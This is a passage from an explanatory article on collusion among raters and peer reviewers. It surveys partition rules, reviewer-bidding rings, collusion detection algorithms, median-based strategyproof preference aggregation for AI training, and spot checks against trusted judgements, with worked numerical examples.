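Impartial rules remove a reason to lie but don't give raters a reason to be honest. Olckers and Walsh point out that a participant who cares only about winning loses nothing by voting carelessly. *Boomerang* (2019) describes the opposite approach, in which ratings have consequences for the person who gives them. On a website for paid online tasks, workers whom an employer rated highly got the earliest access to that employer's future tasks, so an employer who rated a poor worker highly was likely to get the same worker again. Workers saw tasks from employers they had rated highly at the top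 of their lists. In field experiments, both sides gave ratings closer to their private opinions. An arena could similarly send visitors' later questions to the models they had voted for, but this would not deter someone who voted only to help their own employer.

### Why partition does not stop rings

Under the partition rule, ring members in the same group cannot vote for each other, but members of different groups can. Suppose Ann's team is in group A and Bob's is in group B. If they agree to vote for each other, each improves the other's chance of winning. In an ordinary vote, Ann might lose the prize by supporting Bob, but under this rule her vote cannot hurt her own chance.

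With two groups of six, a pair of colluding teams would land in different groups 55% of the time, and a ring of three would be split between the groups 82% of the time. More groups would make such splits more common.

Olckers and Walsh conclude that it is probably impossible to prevent every form of collusion, citing a proof by Alon and colleagues in *Sum of Us*. The proof concerns rules under which no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. An organiser can meet this condition by ignoring the votes and drawing the winners by lot. If $n$ participants compete for $k$ prizes, the winners of the lottery will on average have at least $k/n$ as many votes as the $k$ most popular participants. Alon and colleagues prove that no rule meeting the condition can guarantee more than $k/(n-1)$. With 12 teams and one prize, the lottery guarantees one twelfth, and no such rule can guarantee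 more than one eleventh.

The result holds even if the organiser only wants to prevent collusion between pairs. The proof for 12 teams and one prize goes as follows.

1. Suppose nobody votes. The 12 teams' chances of winning add up to one, so at least two teams, say Ann's and Bob's, have a chance of no more than one eleventh.
2. Ann and Bob now vote for each other. If this improved both their chances, they could profit by colluding. A safe rule must therefore leave at least one of them, say Ann, with a chance of no more than one eleventh.
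3. Ann withdraws her vote for Bob. Since she cannot affect her own chance, it is still no more than one eleventh.
4. Ann now has the only vote in the contest, yet she will usually lose.

This is a worst case, and a pair of colluders may matter little in a contest with hundreds of honest votes. Olckers and Walsh suggest that organisers could accept a small amount of manipulation if the outcome is still good. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of prizes and no payments. Alon and colleagues note that an organiser could remove the motive to lie by paying every loser the value of the prize, though few could afford to. The theorem does not cover contractors who have no entry in the contest.

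### When raters choose what they rate

Many academic conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. The organisers use these bids, along with estimates of each reviewer's expertise, to assign papers. Annotators who choose their own tasks from a list have similar freedom, and a ring can use it to undo the effect of random assignment.

In August, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) told researchers that it had received evidence of possible pacts to bid on one another's papers. For its 2027 conference, it barred the main assignment rounds from having two authors review each other's papers if both had bid to do so. It discouraged such swaps when they arose without bids, and planned to audit the reviews in any that remained. However, a ring of three can avoid swaps if Ann reviews Bob's paper, Bob reviews Carl's and Carl reviews Ann's.

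Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference in *CABAL* to see what a ring of reviewers could gain from bidding. They gave AI models the profiles of 140 researchers and had them bid on and review 100 invented papers, with three reviewers per paper. Ninety-two of the reviewers were also authors, and some of these formed rings of two or three with similar expertise, who bid as strongly as possible on one another's papers. They compared each simulation with one in which the same reviewers were honest.

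Even when everyone was honest, 28–30% of the papers that a ring would have targeted went to at least one ring mate, because papers were matched to reviewers by expertise and ring members worked on similar subjects. When ring members coordinated their bids, the figure rose to 72–77%. If the organiser had drawn three reviewers at random, it would have been only about 4%, even for a ring of three.

Ring mates scored the target papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than honest reviewers of the same papers did. This raised a paper's average by almost 0.9 points compared with the honest simulation. Across the whole conference, the average score rose only from 4.34 to 4.72, even when about half the authors colluded. The 30 highest-scoring papers included about 23 of the 30 that an independent AI grader had ranked highest, the same as when everyone was honest. An organiser who checked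 only the overall results could easily miss the rings. Bids may not expose them either, because honest specialists also bid on one another's papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* examines this problem.

The simulation probably exaggerates what rings could achieve at a well-defended conference. Each step up in a reviewer's interest added two points to the matching score, while a perfect match in expertise added one, so bids usually outweighed expertise. The simulated organiser also did not ban swaps. Because Zhou and colleagues instructed the models to collude, the results cannot show how often real reviewers would try to.

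AAAI's 2026 conference provides better evidence of how much such defences reduce match quality. In *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe how they matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers. They made the assignment partly random, penalised swaps between reviewers who had bid on each other's papers, and discouraged putting past co-authors on the same paper. In the first round, this eliminated all 950 swaps that the previous year's method would have produced and reduced the number of co-author pairs from 1,028 to 158. The assignment kept 97.2% of the highest possible match quality. In a separate test, removing the penalty for swaps brought back 197 swaps and improved match quality by only 0.1%.

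"Match quality" here means a predicted score that combines expertise and bids, so these figures don't show whether the reviews themselves got worse. Bids also still strongly influenced assignments, and more than half of the reviewers who had bid for at least one paper received only papers they had bid for. Ignoring bids would not completely solve the problem. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, by Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, found that reviewers could also manipulate assignments based on the similarity between a paper and their past work.

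AAAI could impose these restrictions because it had thousands of reviewers to choose from. A developer with 1,000 annotators may have only 12 who can judge legal advice in Finnish. If three of them form a ring, a random draw among the 12 again gives the 49% chance of a friendly rater, while a draw from all 1,000 would mostly select people who cannot read the answers.

### Hiding how ratings count

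An organiser can also hide the rules for turning ratings into results, so that raters don't know which dishonest votes would be worth casting. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, analyses a similar idea for workers who have two tasks and know better than their employer which is easier. If the workers don't know how much each task will count towards their pay, they have a reason to divide their effort more evenly instead of favouring the easier task.

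If a contest hides how it uses votes to evaluate entries, honest participants may stop trying because they can't tell what will be rewarded. Xu, Xie and Burtch (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Strategic Opacity in Crowdsourced Quality Evaluations*, using field experiments on 99designs, a website that hosts design contests, and a controlled experiment with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When the use of votes was obscured, participants manipulated votes less and put a greater share of their effort into legitimate work. Xu and colleagues found no noticeable effect on how many people took part.

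These were contestants who could choose between improving their work and gaming the votes. Paid annotators have no entry to improve, and if they don't know what their employer wants, they may give worse ratings. An organiser can avoid this by explaining what makes a good answer without revealing how it weights each rater or which ratings it will check.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes or favouritism by the organiser. This is a serious drawback for a public leaderboard, because model makers and investors need to be able to trust the ranking. The organiser could keep the details secret until voting closes, then publish them with the anonymised votes, but would have to change the rule before the next round.

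## Detecting rings and limiting the weight of any group

Given Alon and colleagues' proof, organisers have little hope of preventing every pact. They can instead deal with collusion after the ratings are in, by finding the colluders or by combining the ratings so that no small group can change the result much. Neither method requires changes to pay or assignments, so organisers can also apply them to old data.

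### Raters who copy one another

The easiest rings to find are those whose members want to be paid without doing the work. One member rates the items and the others copy the ratings, with small changes to avoid suspicion. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, call this collusion "non-adversarial" because the copiers don't care which item does best. Copying can still distort the result, because if five people copy someone with an unusual opinion, that opinion counts six times.

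KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' algorithm compares every pair of raters. It first subtracts each item's average rating, so that two people don't look alike merely because they both liked a popular item. It then calculates the cosine similarity between their departures from the average. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two raters' departures on item $t$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

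This is 1 when the departures follow exactly the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The algorithm flags any pair above 0.85.

Suppose Ann's marks for five answers differ from the average by +3, −2, +1, −3 and +2. Bob copies her but changes three of the marks by a point, which gives him +2, −2, +2, −3 and +1. Their similarity is 0.94. Carl works alone and differs from the average by +1, +2, −2, −1 and +3, so his similarity to Ann is 0.26.

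KhudaBukhsh and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,100 simulated surveys, each with 60 raters and 20 items. Even when half the raters colluded, 99% of those it flagged were colluders, and it found 93% of all colluders. They also tested it on real ratings from an online retailer, in which 123 people scored 20 products from 1 to 10. Thirty-six of them later admitted to colluding, in about six rings of 2 to 11 members. The algorithm found about 95% of these known colluders, and about 86% of the people it flagged were known colluders. Some of the other people it flagged may have colluded without admitting it.

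To correct for collusion, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues counted each ring as a single rater whose rating was the ring's average. They compared the corrected ratings with those they would have got from perfect knowledge of the rings. Without the correction, collusion shifted products' average ratings by a median of 5.33% and a maximum of 17.94%. With it, the median shift was 0.70% and the maximum was 2.85%.

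Detection was easier in the simulations than it would be in real life, because simulated honest raters drew each rating independently and so had no lasting tastes that two of them could share. A real copier could also try to avoid detection by adding a few wildly different ratings, which KhudaBukhsh and colleagues left for future work.

Their algorithm is unsuitable for questions with right answers, where skilled raters agree because they are both correct. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, address this by estimating each rater's accuracy and the amount of copying together. If two raters copy on a share $H$ of their tasks, they agree on

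$$H + (1 - H) \times \text{agreement when working independently}$$

In the earlier payment example, two raters who were each right 80% of the time agreed on 68% of comparisons. If two equally accurate raters agreed on 84%, the formula would give $H = 0.5$, as if they had copied on half the comparisons. But the formula cannot distinguish copying from shared error, because these raters would agree just as often without ever having spoken if they judged half the comparisons carefully and chose the longer answer in the rest.

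### Rings that leave fewer traces

Raters who copy one another can be detected because their ratings match across many items, but reviewers who trade favours only need to coordinate on a few papers and can review the rest honestly. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) investigated whether conference organisers could find rings of these reviewers from their bids and a list of who wrote which paper.

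They used real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on AI agents, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers, and a partly artificial dataset, S2ORC, with 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers. They assumed that all the existing bids were honest, then chose reviewers at random to form a ring and added bids by them on one another's papers. They then ran several algorithms for finding groups with unusually many bids among themselves, including Fraudar, which other researchers had designed to find fake product reviews.

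In the AAMAS data, Fraudar and one other algorithm worked very well on rings of 20 or more members who had bid on at least 80% of one another's papers. Both missed rings of 14, even when the members had bid on all of one another's papers. In the S2ORC data, the algorithms did poorly even on rings of 26 whose members had bid on 80% of one another's papers.

When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the ring by more than 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both the list and the ring, divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, a list of 20 people that included seven of the ten colluders would have an overlap of 7 out of 23, or about 30%.

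Rings are hard to detect partly because some honest groups look just like them. S2ORC contained many groups of four honest reviewers in which each had bid on all the others' papers. But the algorithms also missed some rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. They were not given the size of the ring, so they had to weigh small, dense groups against larger, looser ones.

Rings could get a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers in the AAMAS data, and up to 24% in S2ORC, without being detected.

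Jecmen and colleagues looked only at bids and authorship, and other information, such as past co-authorship, might help detect rings. But they chose ring members at random. Real colluders probably share a field, as in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, so their bids would look less suspicious. Arena voters who are honest except when they recognise their employer's model would be similarly hard to find.

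### Removing a group to see what changes

Organisers can also look for a ring's effect on the outcome. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, borrow an idea from Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auctions, in which the auctioneer works out how the auction would have ended without each bidder. They remove a suspected group's reviews, recalculate the results and measure three things:

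- how many of the group's own papers lose their place among the accepted papers
- how much the average scores of other people's papers rise
- how much reviewers had disagreed about the group's papers, since inflated scores clash with honest ones.

Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, eight of them by members of a group of 20 reviewers. Without the group's reviews, only five of the eight would get in. To find out whether a loss of three is unusual, the organiser repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of 20 reviewers. If at most one of those groups would lose three or more papers, the organiser flags the original group.

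Rabinovitz and colleagues used real review scores but had to add the rings themselves. Their main dataset contained 10,022 reviews of 2,594 papers from ICLR 2021, a machine-learning conference. Because its reviewers were anonymous, the researchers created artificial reviewers and assigned papers to them at random. A smaller dataset came from an experiment with 136 identified reviewers. In both datasets, the researchers picked ring members at random, made them 2.5 times as likely to review one another's papers, and altered their scores. Some rings gave friends top marks and rivals very low ones, while others changed scores only slightly.

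When Rabinovitz and colleagues specified which group to test, the three measures together reliably detected most kinds of ring with at least about 20 members in the ICLR data (less than 1% of reviewers) and 25 in the smaller dataset (18% of reviewers).

Organisers rarely have a list of suspects, so Rabinovitz and colleagues also developed a search. It groups reviewers with similar research interests and institutions, then adds or removes one person at a time to make the group look as suspicious as possible. They tested it on rings that used the most aggressive strategy, running a separate search for each of the three measures. Together, the three searches found about 80% of the ring, but at best only about 55% of the people they picked were colluders. Of the people picked by at least two searches, over 90% were colluders when the ring was large, but this group included only about 20% of the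 ring.

The search did worse on small rings. The longer list still had about 150 names, so with a ring of 30, at least 120 of the people on it were innocent.

These tests show little about how often the method would wrongly flag honest colleagues. The method compares suspects with random groups, but specialists who sincerely admire one another's work may also affect the results more than a random group would. The search tests could not show this because Rabinovitz and colleagues had matched the ICLR reviewers with research profiles at random, so honest reviewers in the same field scored no more alike than strangers.

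The method also works only if most raters are honest. Once a ring approaches half the pool, its scores become the norm and no longer stand out. The same problem could arise without collusion in a panel of AI judges if most of them shared an error.

### Limiting what any rater can change

An organiser can combine ratings so that a few dishonest ones make little difference, without having to look for colluders. Suppose five raters give an answer 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average is 5.8 and the median, or middle mark, is 6. If the last rater gives 10 instead of 7, the average rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 6.

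Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to training AI models. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In their model, labellers care about different features of an answer, and the developer wants to satisfy them as much as possible on average.

One of their examples shows how a labeller can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ann cares only about warmth and Bob only about brevity, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features. Answer B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both labellers report their preferences honestly, A gives them a total satisfaction of 1 and B gives them 0.75, so the developer trains the model to answer like A.

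Now suppose Ann pretends to dislike brevity by reporting a weight of −1. This cancels Bob's preference, so only warmth appears to matter, and the developer chooses B. Ann's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Ann can do this without stating any weights, because the developer estimates them from her choices. The more consistently she picks the wordier of two equally warm answers, the more she seems to dislike brevity. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if labellers could change only which answer they preferred, and not how strongly, the usual training method would approach a strategyproof voting rule.

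In the worst case, a single labeller can ruin the result for nearly everyone. Suppose 99 labellers care mildly about accuracy and one cares only about politeness. If the slightly more polite answers are full of emoji, that labeller could pretend to care intensely about emoji, which nobody wants. The developer might then choose an inaccurate answer that is barely more polite. This works only if one labeller's pretended preference can outweigh the mild preferences of the other 99, so the developer could prevent it here by scaling every labeller's weights to the same total.

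A median offers more general protection. Suppose Carl joins Ann and Bob and has the same preferences as Bob. If the developer takes the median weight for each feature, warmth gets 0 and brevity gets 1, whatever Ann reports. If the developer took the average, Ann could still get answer B by giving brevity a weight of −2. But if Carl colluded with Ann, they would control both medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantees cover labellers who misreport alone, not rings.

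Their full method has three steps.

1. The developer estimates each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the labellers' weights.
3. The developer trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

The guarantees require that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by making its answers warmer without making them longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, a strategyproof method with $k$ labellers cannot guarantee more than $1/k$ of the greatest possible satisfaction.

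Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. All ten like an eleventh answer nearly as much as their favourite, so choosing it would give a total of almost 10. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, implies that a strategyproof rule without randomness must either always follow the same voter or only choose between two options. Following one labeller here would give a total of about 1, a tenth of what was possible.

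With their assumptions, the median method does much better, though labellers can still gain slightly by lying because the developer has to estimate their weights. If there are $d$ features and each of the $k$ labellers makes $n$ comparisons, the limits are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{loss of quality} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

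These simplified formulas leave out constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The $\sqrt{d/k}$ term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the developer adds labellers. The other term comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of labellers. If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

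The calculation assumes that the median gets close to the average when there are many labellers, which isn't always true. If 40% of labellers care strongly about whether answers work with screen readers and the rest don't care at all, the median weight is zero however many labellers there are. A median also gives no extra weight to more skilled labellers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that even when everyone is honest, a median can do worse than following the most accurate labeller, however long the work continues.

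Medians work badly when few people have rated an item, because a small ring may be the majority of its raters. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes limiting how far any one voter can move each score. If the limit is 0.1 points, five colluders can move a score by at most 0.5, even if almost nobody else has voted. This limit could suit an arena where visitors may vote as often as they like, but one person with 50 accounts would count as 50 voters.

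### When honest raters look like a ring

Limits on influence apply to every rater, but detection singles out particular raters, so it can harm innocent ones. In the Eurovision Song Contest, for example, neighbouring countries that give each other high marks may have a pact or may just like similar music.

A larger share of accusations are false when colluders are rare. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' figures imply that their algorithm flagged about 7% of the raters who were not known colluders. This did little harm to its accuracy because about 30% of the raters had colluded. But if only 20 raters in a pool of 1,000 colluded, the same error rates would lead the algorithm to flag 19 colluders and about 69 honest raters, so nearly four in five of those flagged would be innocent.

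The error rate could also be higher in a larger pool. Because the algorithm compares every pair, an honest rater in a pool of 1,000 has 999 chances to resemble someone else, compared with 122 in the retailer's data. Collecting more ratings from each person makes accidental resemblance less likely, but people with similar tastes will still give similar ratings.

Skilled colluders are harder to detect. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) simulated reviewers who met online, agreed to trade favours and disguised their bids. Even the best detector missed most of the colluders, and most of the reviewers it flagged were honest. Xing and Brian also argue that detection deters collusion only when the chance of being caught is high enough, so improving a weak detector may not discourage anyone.

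False alarms matter less if a flag leads to a check instead of a penalty. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) calls collusion impossible to detect without trusted labels. It proposes that a platform sometimes pay extra to find out how much effort workers put in, and use machine learning to decide when this is worth the cost.

In the pool of 1,000, the organiser could compare 20 ratings from each of the 88 flagged raters with trusted judgements. This would take 1,760 judgements, while checking everyone would take 20,000. Flagged raters whose work was good could carry on. On questions of taste, where a trusted judge may disagree with an honest rater, the organiser could instead give the flagged raters new items to rate under supervision and see whether they still agreed with one another.

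Jecmen and colleagues advise conferences to investigate suspects thoroughly by hand before acting against them. Rabinovitz and colleagues suggest "soft quarantines", in which the organiser stops flagged reviewers from reviewing one another's papers and gives them less reviewing to do. An organiser could also count two suspects as one rater until a check is complete. Honest suspects would temporarily lose some influence but keep their pay and reputation.

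The organiser should also check some unflagged raters at random, because detection may miss a careful ring. Research on adversarial crowdsourcing suggests that a few trusted ratings can help even when most raters are dishonest.

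## Checking a sample of ratings against trusted judgements

Payment rules and most ways of detecting rings compare raters only with one another. An organiser can use these comparisons to learn whether raters agree, but not whether they are right. In the earlier payment example, raters who compared lengths earned more than honest ones. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no payment rule can always prevent this if it uses only the raters' reports and no advance knowledge of how they judge.

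Raters cannot agree among themselves to change a judgement made outside the pool. In the example, honest raters were right 80% of the time, and raters who compared lengths were right half the time. Suppose the organiser compares 20 of each rater's choices with trusted answers and requires at least 14 matches. About 91% of the honest raters would pass, but only about 6% of those who compared lengths. Raters who reversed all their answers would almost never pass.

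### How often to check

Suppose a rater gains $g$ from a false report, the organiser checks a random share $p$ of ratings, and a rater who fails a check loses $L$. A false report is then worth $g - pL$ on average, so it does not pay when

$$pL > g, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{g}{L}$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, the organiser has to check more than 10% of ratings. Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks needed. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even checking every rating is not enough. A contractor who could be dropped from the job stands to lose far more than the few minutes saved on one comparison. An arena voter who works for a model maker may gain a lot from a better ranking, and the site can do little more than discard the votes and close the account.

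Honest raters also fail some checks. Suppose raters save effort worth 1 by comparing lengths, and lose 10 whenever a checked choice differs from the trusted answer. Honest raters lose 2 per check on average and raters who compare lengths lose 5, so honesty saves only 3 per check. The organiser now has to check more than a third of the ratings. In general, if $m_h$ is how often honest reports match the trusted answer and $m_d$ is how often dishonest ones do, the condition is

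$$p > \frac{g}{L\,(m_h - m_d)}$$

This formula does not depend on other raters' behaviour, so checks work against members of a ring as well as against individuals, unless the ring's members share their gains. If one member's false report is worth 1 to each of five members, and they agree to split any penalty, their joint gain is 5. With a penalty of 10 and checks that never fail an honest report, the organiser would have to check more than half the ratings to deter the false report.

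### Making a few checks go further

De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, describe an American university class with no checks on the students' marking. Each of the 83 students used an online tool, CrowdGrader, to mark five submissions per homework assignment. Part of their grade depended on how close their marks were to other students' marks.

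The first assignments were easy, and many submissions deserved top marks. As the course went on, more students gave top marks to everything, reaching 60% on the 13th assignment. This saved them work and earned them high grades for both homework and marking. Students who marked carefully got low marking grades because they disagreed with the rest, which gave them a reason to start giving everything top marks too.

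De Alfaro and colleagues' simplest remedy is for the instructor to mark some submissions too. Students who reviewed one of these are graded by their distance from the instructor's mark, and the others by their distance from their peers' average. Suppose everyone gives a submission a mark that is $d$ points too high. A student who reads it and lowers their mark will do better if the instructor has marked it but worse if not. The student's best choice is to move a fraction $p$ of the way towards the true mark, where $p$ is the chance of a check. If reading costs $C$ and marking counts for a share $w$ of the final grade, reading is worthwhile when

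$$p > \sqrt{\frac{C}{w\,d^2}}$$

In their example, marking counts for a quarter of the grade, and a student who spends five minutes reading a submission gives up a sixteenth of a point that they could have earned by improving their own homework. The chance of a check has to be more than 50% to correct an error of one point. The instructor can reach that by marking 13 submissions in a class of 100, but would need to mark about 130 in a class of 1,000.

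For larger classes, they propose a hierarchy with the instructor at the top. For example, the instructor might check five students by marking one submission that each of them also marks. Each of those students checks five others in the same way, and so on. Four layers contain 780 students (5 + 25 + 125 + 625), yet the instructor marks only five submissions. All the students do the same work, and none of them knows which of their five submissions their checker has also marked.

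The students in the top layer have a reason to be honest because an honest instructor checks them. They in turn are honest checkers for the next layer, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. Each review has a one in five chance of being checked, so the deterrence condition with $p = 1/5$ requires the penalty for a false mark to be more than five times the effort it saves.

A developer could use the same structure with its own experts at the top and annotators below. But a careless annotator in the top layer of annotators would have 155 people below them who might lose pay for correct ratings. Gao and colleagues add that the argument holds only if raters know which layer they are in.

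De Alfaro and colleagues' classroom results come from the simpler scheme. Before they introduced it, 24.3% of students gave top marks to every submission they reviewed. On the 31 assignments where instructors or teaching assistants also marked some submissions, 11.3% did. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion to give undeserved top marks effectively ceased. This seems too strong, because when instructors checked submissions that students had given top marks, they gave only 73% of them a mark within 10% of the maximum. The instructors who chose to use the scheme may also have taught different kinds of classes.

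### Finding good items when most raters are unreliable

An organiser can also use trusted ratings to decide which raters to believe, without penalising anyone. This approach suits volunteers, who have no pay to lose. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that it can work even when reliable raters are a minority.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters are reliable and the other 700 may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable ones behave. A ring of 300 could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but swap the items, so that bad ones get the high ratings. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone which group was honest. But a pool of 1,000 contains at most three separate groups of 300, so the organiser only has to rate enough items to choose among them.

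Two raters in a large pool may have rated no items in common, which makes the groups hard to detect. The algorithm deals with this in four steps.

1. The organiser gives each rater a random selection of items to rate.
2. A computer fills in a table that estimates which items each rater would put among the best. It looks for a table that fits the ratings but has few distinct patterns, because reliable raters should have nearly identical rows.
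3. The organiser rates some random items after everyone else has finished.
4. The computer picks the rows that best match the organiser's ratings, averages them and turns the result into a list of the best items.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who are reliable, $\beta$ the share of items the organiser wants to select, and $\varepsilon$ the loss of quality the organiser will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm has at least a 99% chance of choosing a list whose average quality is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible list, provided that

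$$\text{ratings per rater} \gtrsim \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3 \varepsilon^4} \qquad\qquad \text{organiser's ratings} \gtrsim \frac{\ln(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Neither number grows with the size of the pool if there are as many items as raters. The formulas leave out constants, so they mainly show how the amount of work changes. For example, if the share of reliable raters falls by half, each rater has to do eight times as much work.

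With 20% reliable raters, a target of the best 10% of items and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the formulas give 12.5 million ratings per rater and about 6,200 from the organiser, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues think the work per rater can be reduced, but they show that the organiser's share is close to the minimum, at least when reliable raters are scarce. The result proves that the organiser can still find good items when most raters are dishonest, but the method is not yet practical.

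The method treats an honest group with a shared error the same way as a colluding ring. If 600 of the 1,000 raters sincerely preferred long answers and the organiser did not, the algorithm would pass them over. It counts raters as reliable only if their errors are independent and they rank items in roughly the same order as the organiser.

### Correcting marks with known papers

Besides rewarding honest raters or ignoring dishonest ones, an organiser can measure how each rater errs and correct for it. Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2024), in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, designed such a system for peer grading by students who want their rivals to do badly. They had surveyed 549 students at a technical institute in India, and 49% expected their classmates to mark harshly to improve their own rank. They asked about classmates because students would probably not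 admit to doing this themselves.

The teaching staff mark a small number of papers, called probes. Half the papers each student receives are probes, and students cannot tell which. The staff use the probes to estimate each student's bias and reliability. Bias is how far the student's marks are above or below the true marks on average, and reliability is how little the errors vary around that average.

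Suppose Ann's marks on two probes are 2 points and 1 point too low. Her bias is −1.5, so when she gives another paper 5, the system corrects it to 6.5. Bob gives one probe a point too many and the other 3 points too few. His bias is −1, so the 8 he gives to the same paper becomes 9. But his errors have four times the standard deviation of Ann's. The system weights marks by the inverse of this figure, so Ann's corrected mark counts four times as much as Bob's:

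$$\frac{4 \times 6.5 + 1 \times 9}{5} = 7$$

The full formula also includes the usual class average, as if it were the mark of another grader.

Students earn credit based on how much their marks improved the final mark. If the paper's author accepts a final mark of 7, it counts as the true mark. Without Ann, the final mark would have been 9, an error of 2 points. Without Bob, it would have been 6.5, an error of half a point. The system squares these errors, so Ann earns 4 units of credit and Bob earns 0.25.

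Students can ask the staff to mark their paper again, and Chakraborty and colleagues assume they do so only when their mark is too low. Careless marking therefore helps the marker's rivals, who keep marks that are too high and appeal against those that are too low. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that students gain nothing from marking with a consistent bias and always gain from marking more precisely, provided they don't care more about other people's scores than about their own. The proof leaves out the effort of marking, which they deal with in a modified version.

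They tried the system on a weekly quiz in a computing course, and the final score was wrong for only one of 41 quiz parts. The system was significantly more accurate than taking the median mark, which is what the course websites Coursera and edX do.

The system is much weaker against rings. It assumes that students mark every paper with the same bias, so it would not correct a student who marked honestly except when rating a friend. Members of a ring could also identify the probes by comparing which papers they marked. If 100 students each mark two probes from a set of ten, each probe has 20 markers, while an ordinary paper has two or three. The students in this class who distorted marks lowered them, so the experiment did not test the system against favours.

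### Whether to combine checks with peer prediction

An organiser who checks some ratings must still decide what to pay for the rest. In a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao and colleagues argue that peer prediction is worse than paying the same for every unchecked rating, even though equal pay ignores what raters' agreement might reveal about their work.

The raters in the earlier example can save effort worth 1 on each pair by comparing lengths. The organiser pays 10 when a checked choice matches the trusted answer, so honest raters earn an average of 8 per check and raters who compare lengths earn 5. If all unchecked comparisons pay the same, raters do better by being honest once the organiser checks more than a third of comparisons.

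Now suppose the organiser uses the rule that subtracts chance agreement for unchecked comparisons, again multiplied by 10. Raters who all compare lengths earn 5 on each of these comparisons, while raters who are all honest earn about 1.7. After allowing for effort, an honest group earns more only if the organiser checks more than about 68% of comparisons. A rater who became honest while the others continued to compare lengths would earn nothing on unchecked comparisons and gain by switching only if the organiser checked more than 75%.

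De Alfaro and colleagues' classroom example has the same problem, because students who mark honestly lose credit when their peers do not. If all unchecked students had received the same marking grade, a 25% chance of being checked would have been enough, rather than 50%.

Gao and colleagues prove that when raters share an effortless cue, this holds for every peer prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge. Adding one of these rules never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. If all unchecked ratings earn the same pay, honesty is also each rater's best choice whatever the others do. They report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

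Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, set out to "refute, or at least qualify" this conclusion. Gao and colleagues count only the checks as an expense and treat rewards as free, which makes sense when the rewards are grades or points. Xu and colleagues consider an organiser who pays raters money, cannot fine them, and wants a certain level of effort as cheaply as possible. With few checks, pay depends heavily on luck, so the organiser has to offer larger prizes to motivate raters. Peer prediction uses every rating, so pay depends less on luck.

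One study rates each payment rule by the share of tasks an organiser would have to check to motivate raters equally well. It simulated 50 raters who each judged 50 tasks, with error rates taken from real online workers, and paid them according to how many others they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, Correlated Agreement motivated raters as well as checking slightly less than half the tasks, and plain agreement did as well as checking more than 60%.

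But plain agreement is also the rule that pays raters most when they all choose the first answer without reading. It did well in Xu and colleagues' study because they assumed that raters always report what they see, and varied only how hard raters work. Their result shows that peer prediction can measure effort among honest raters, but it does not address Gao and colleagues' objection about raters who have settled on a shared cue. An organiser worried about rings should therefore pay the same amount for every unchecked rating. Agreement among raters could still help the organiser decide which ratings to check, and Gao and colleagues suggest studying checks that depend on what raters report.

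### When the trusted judgement is in doubt

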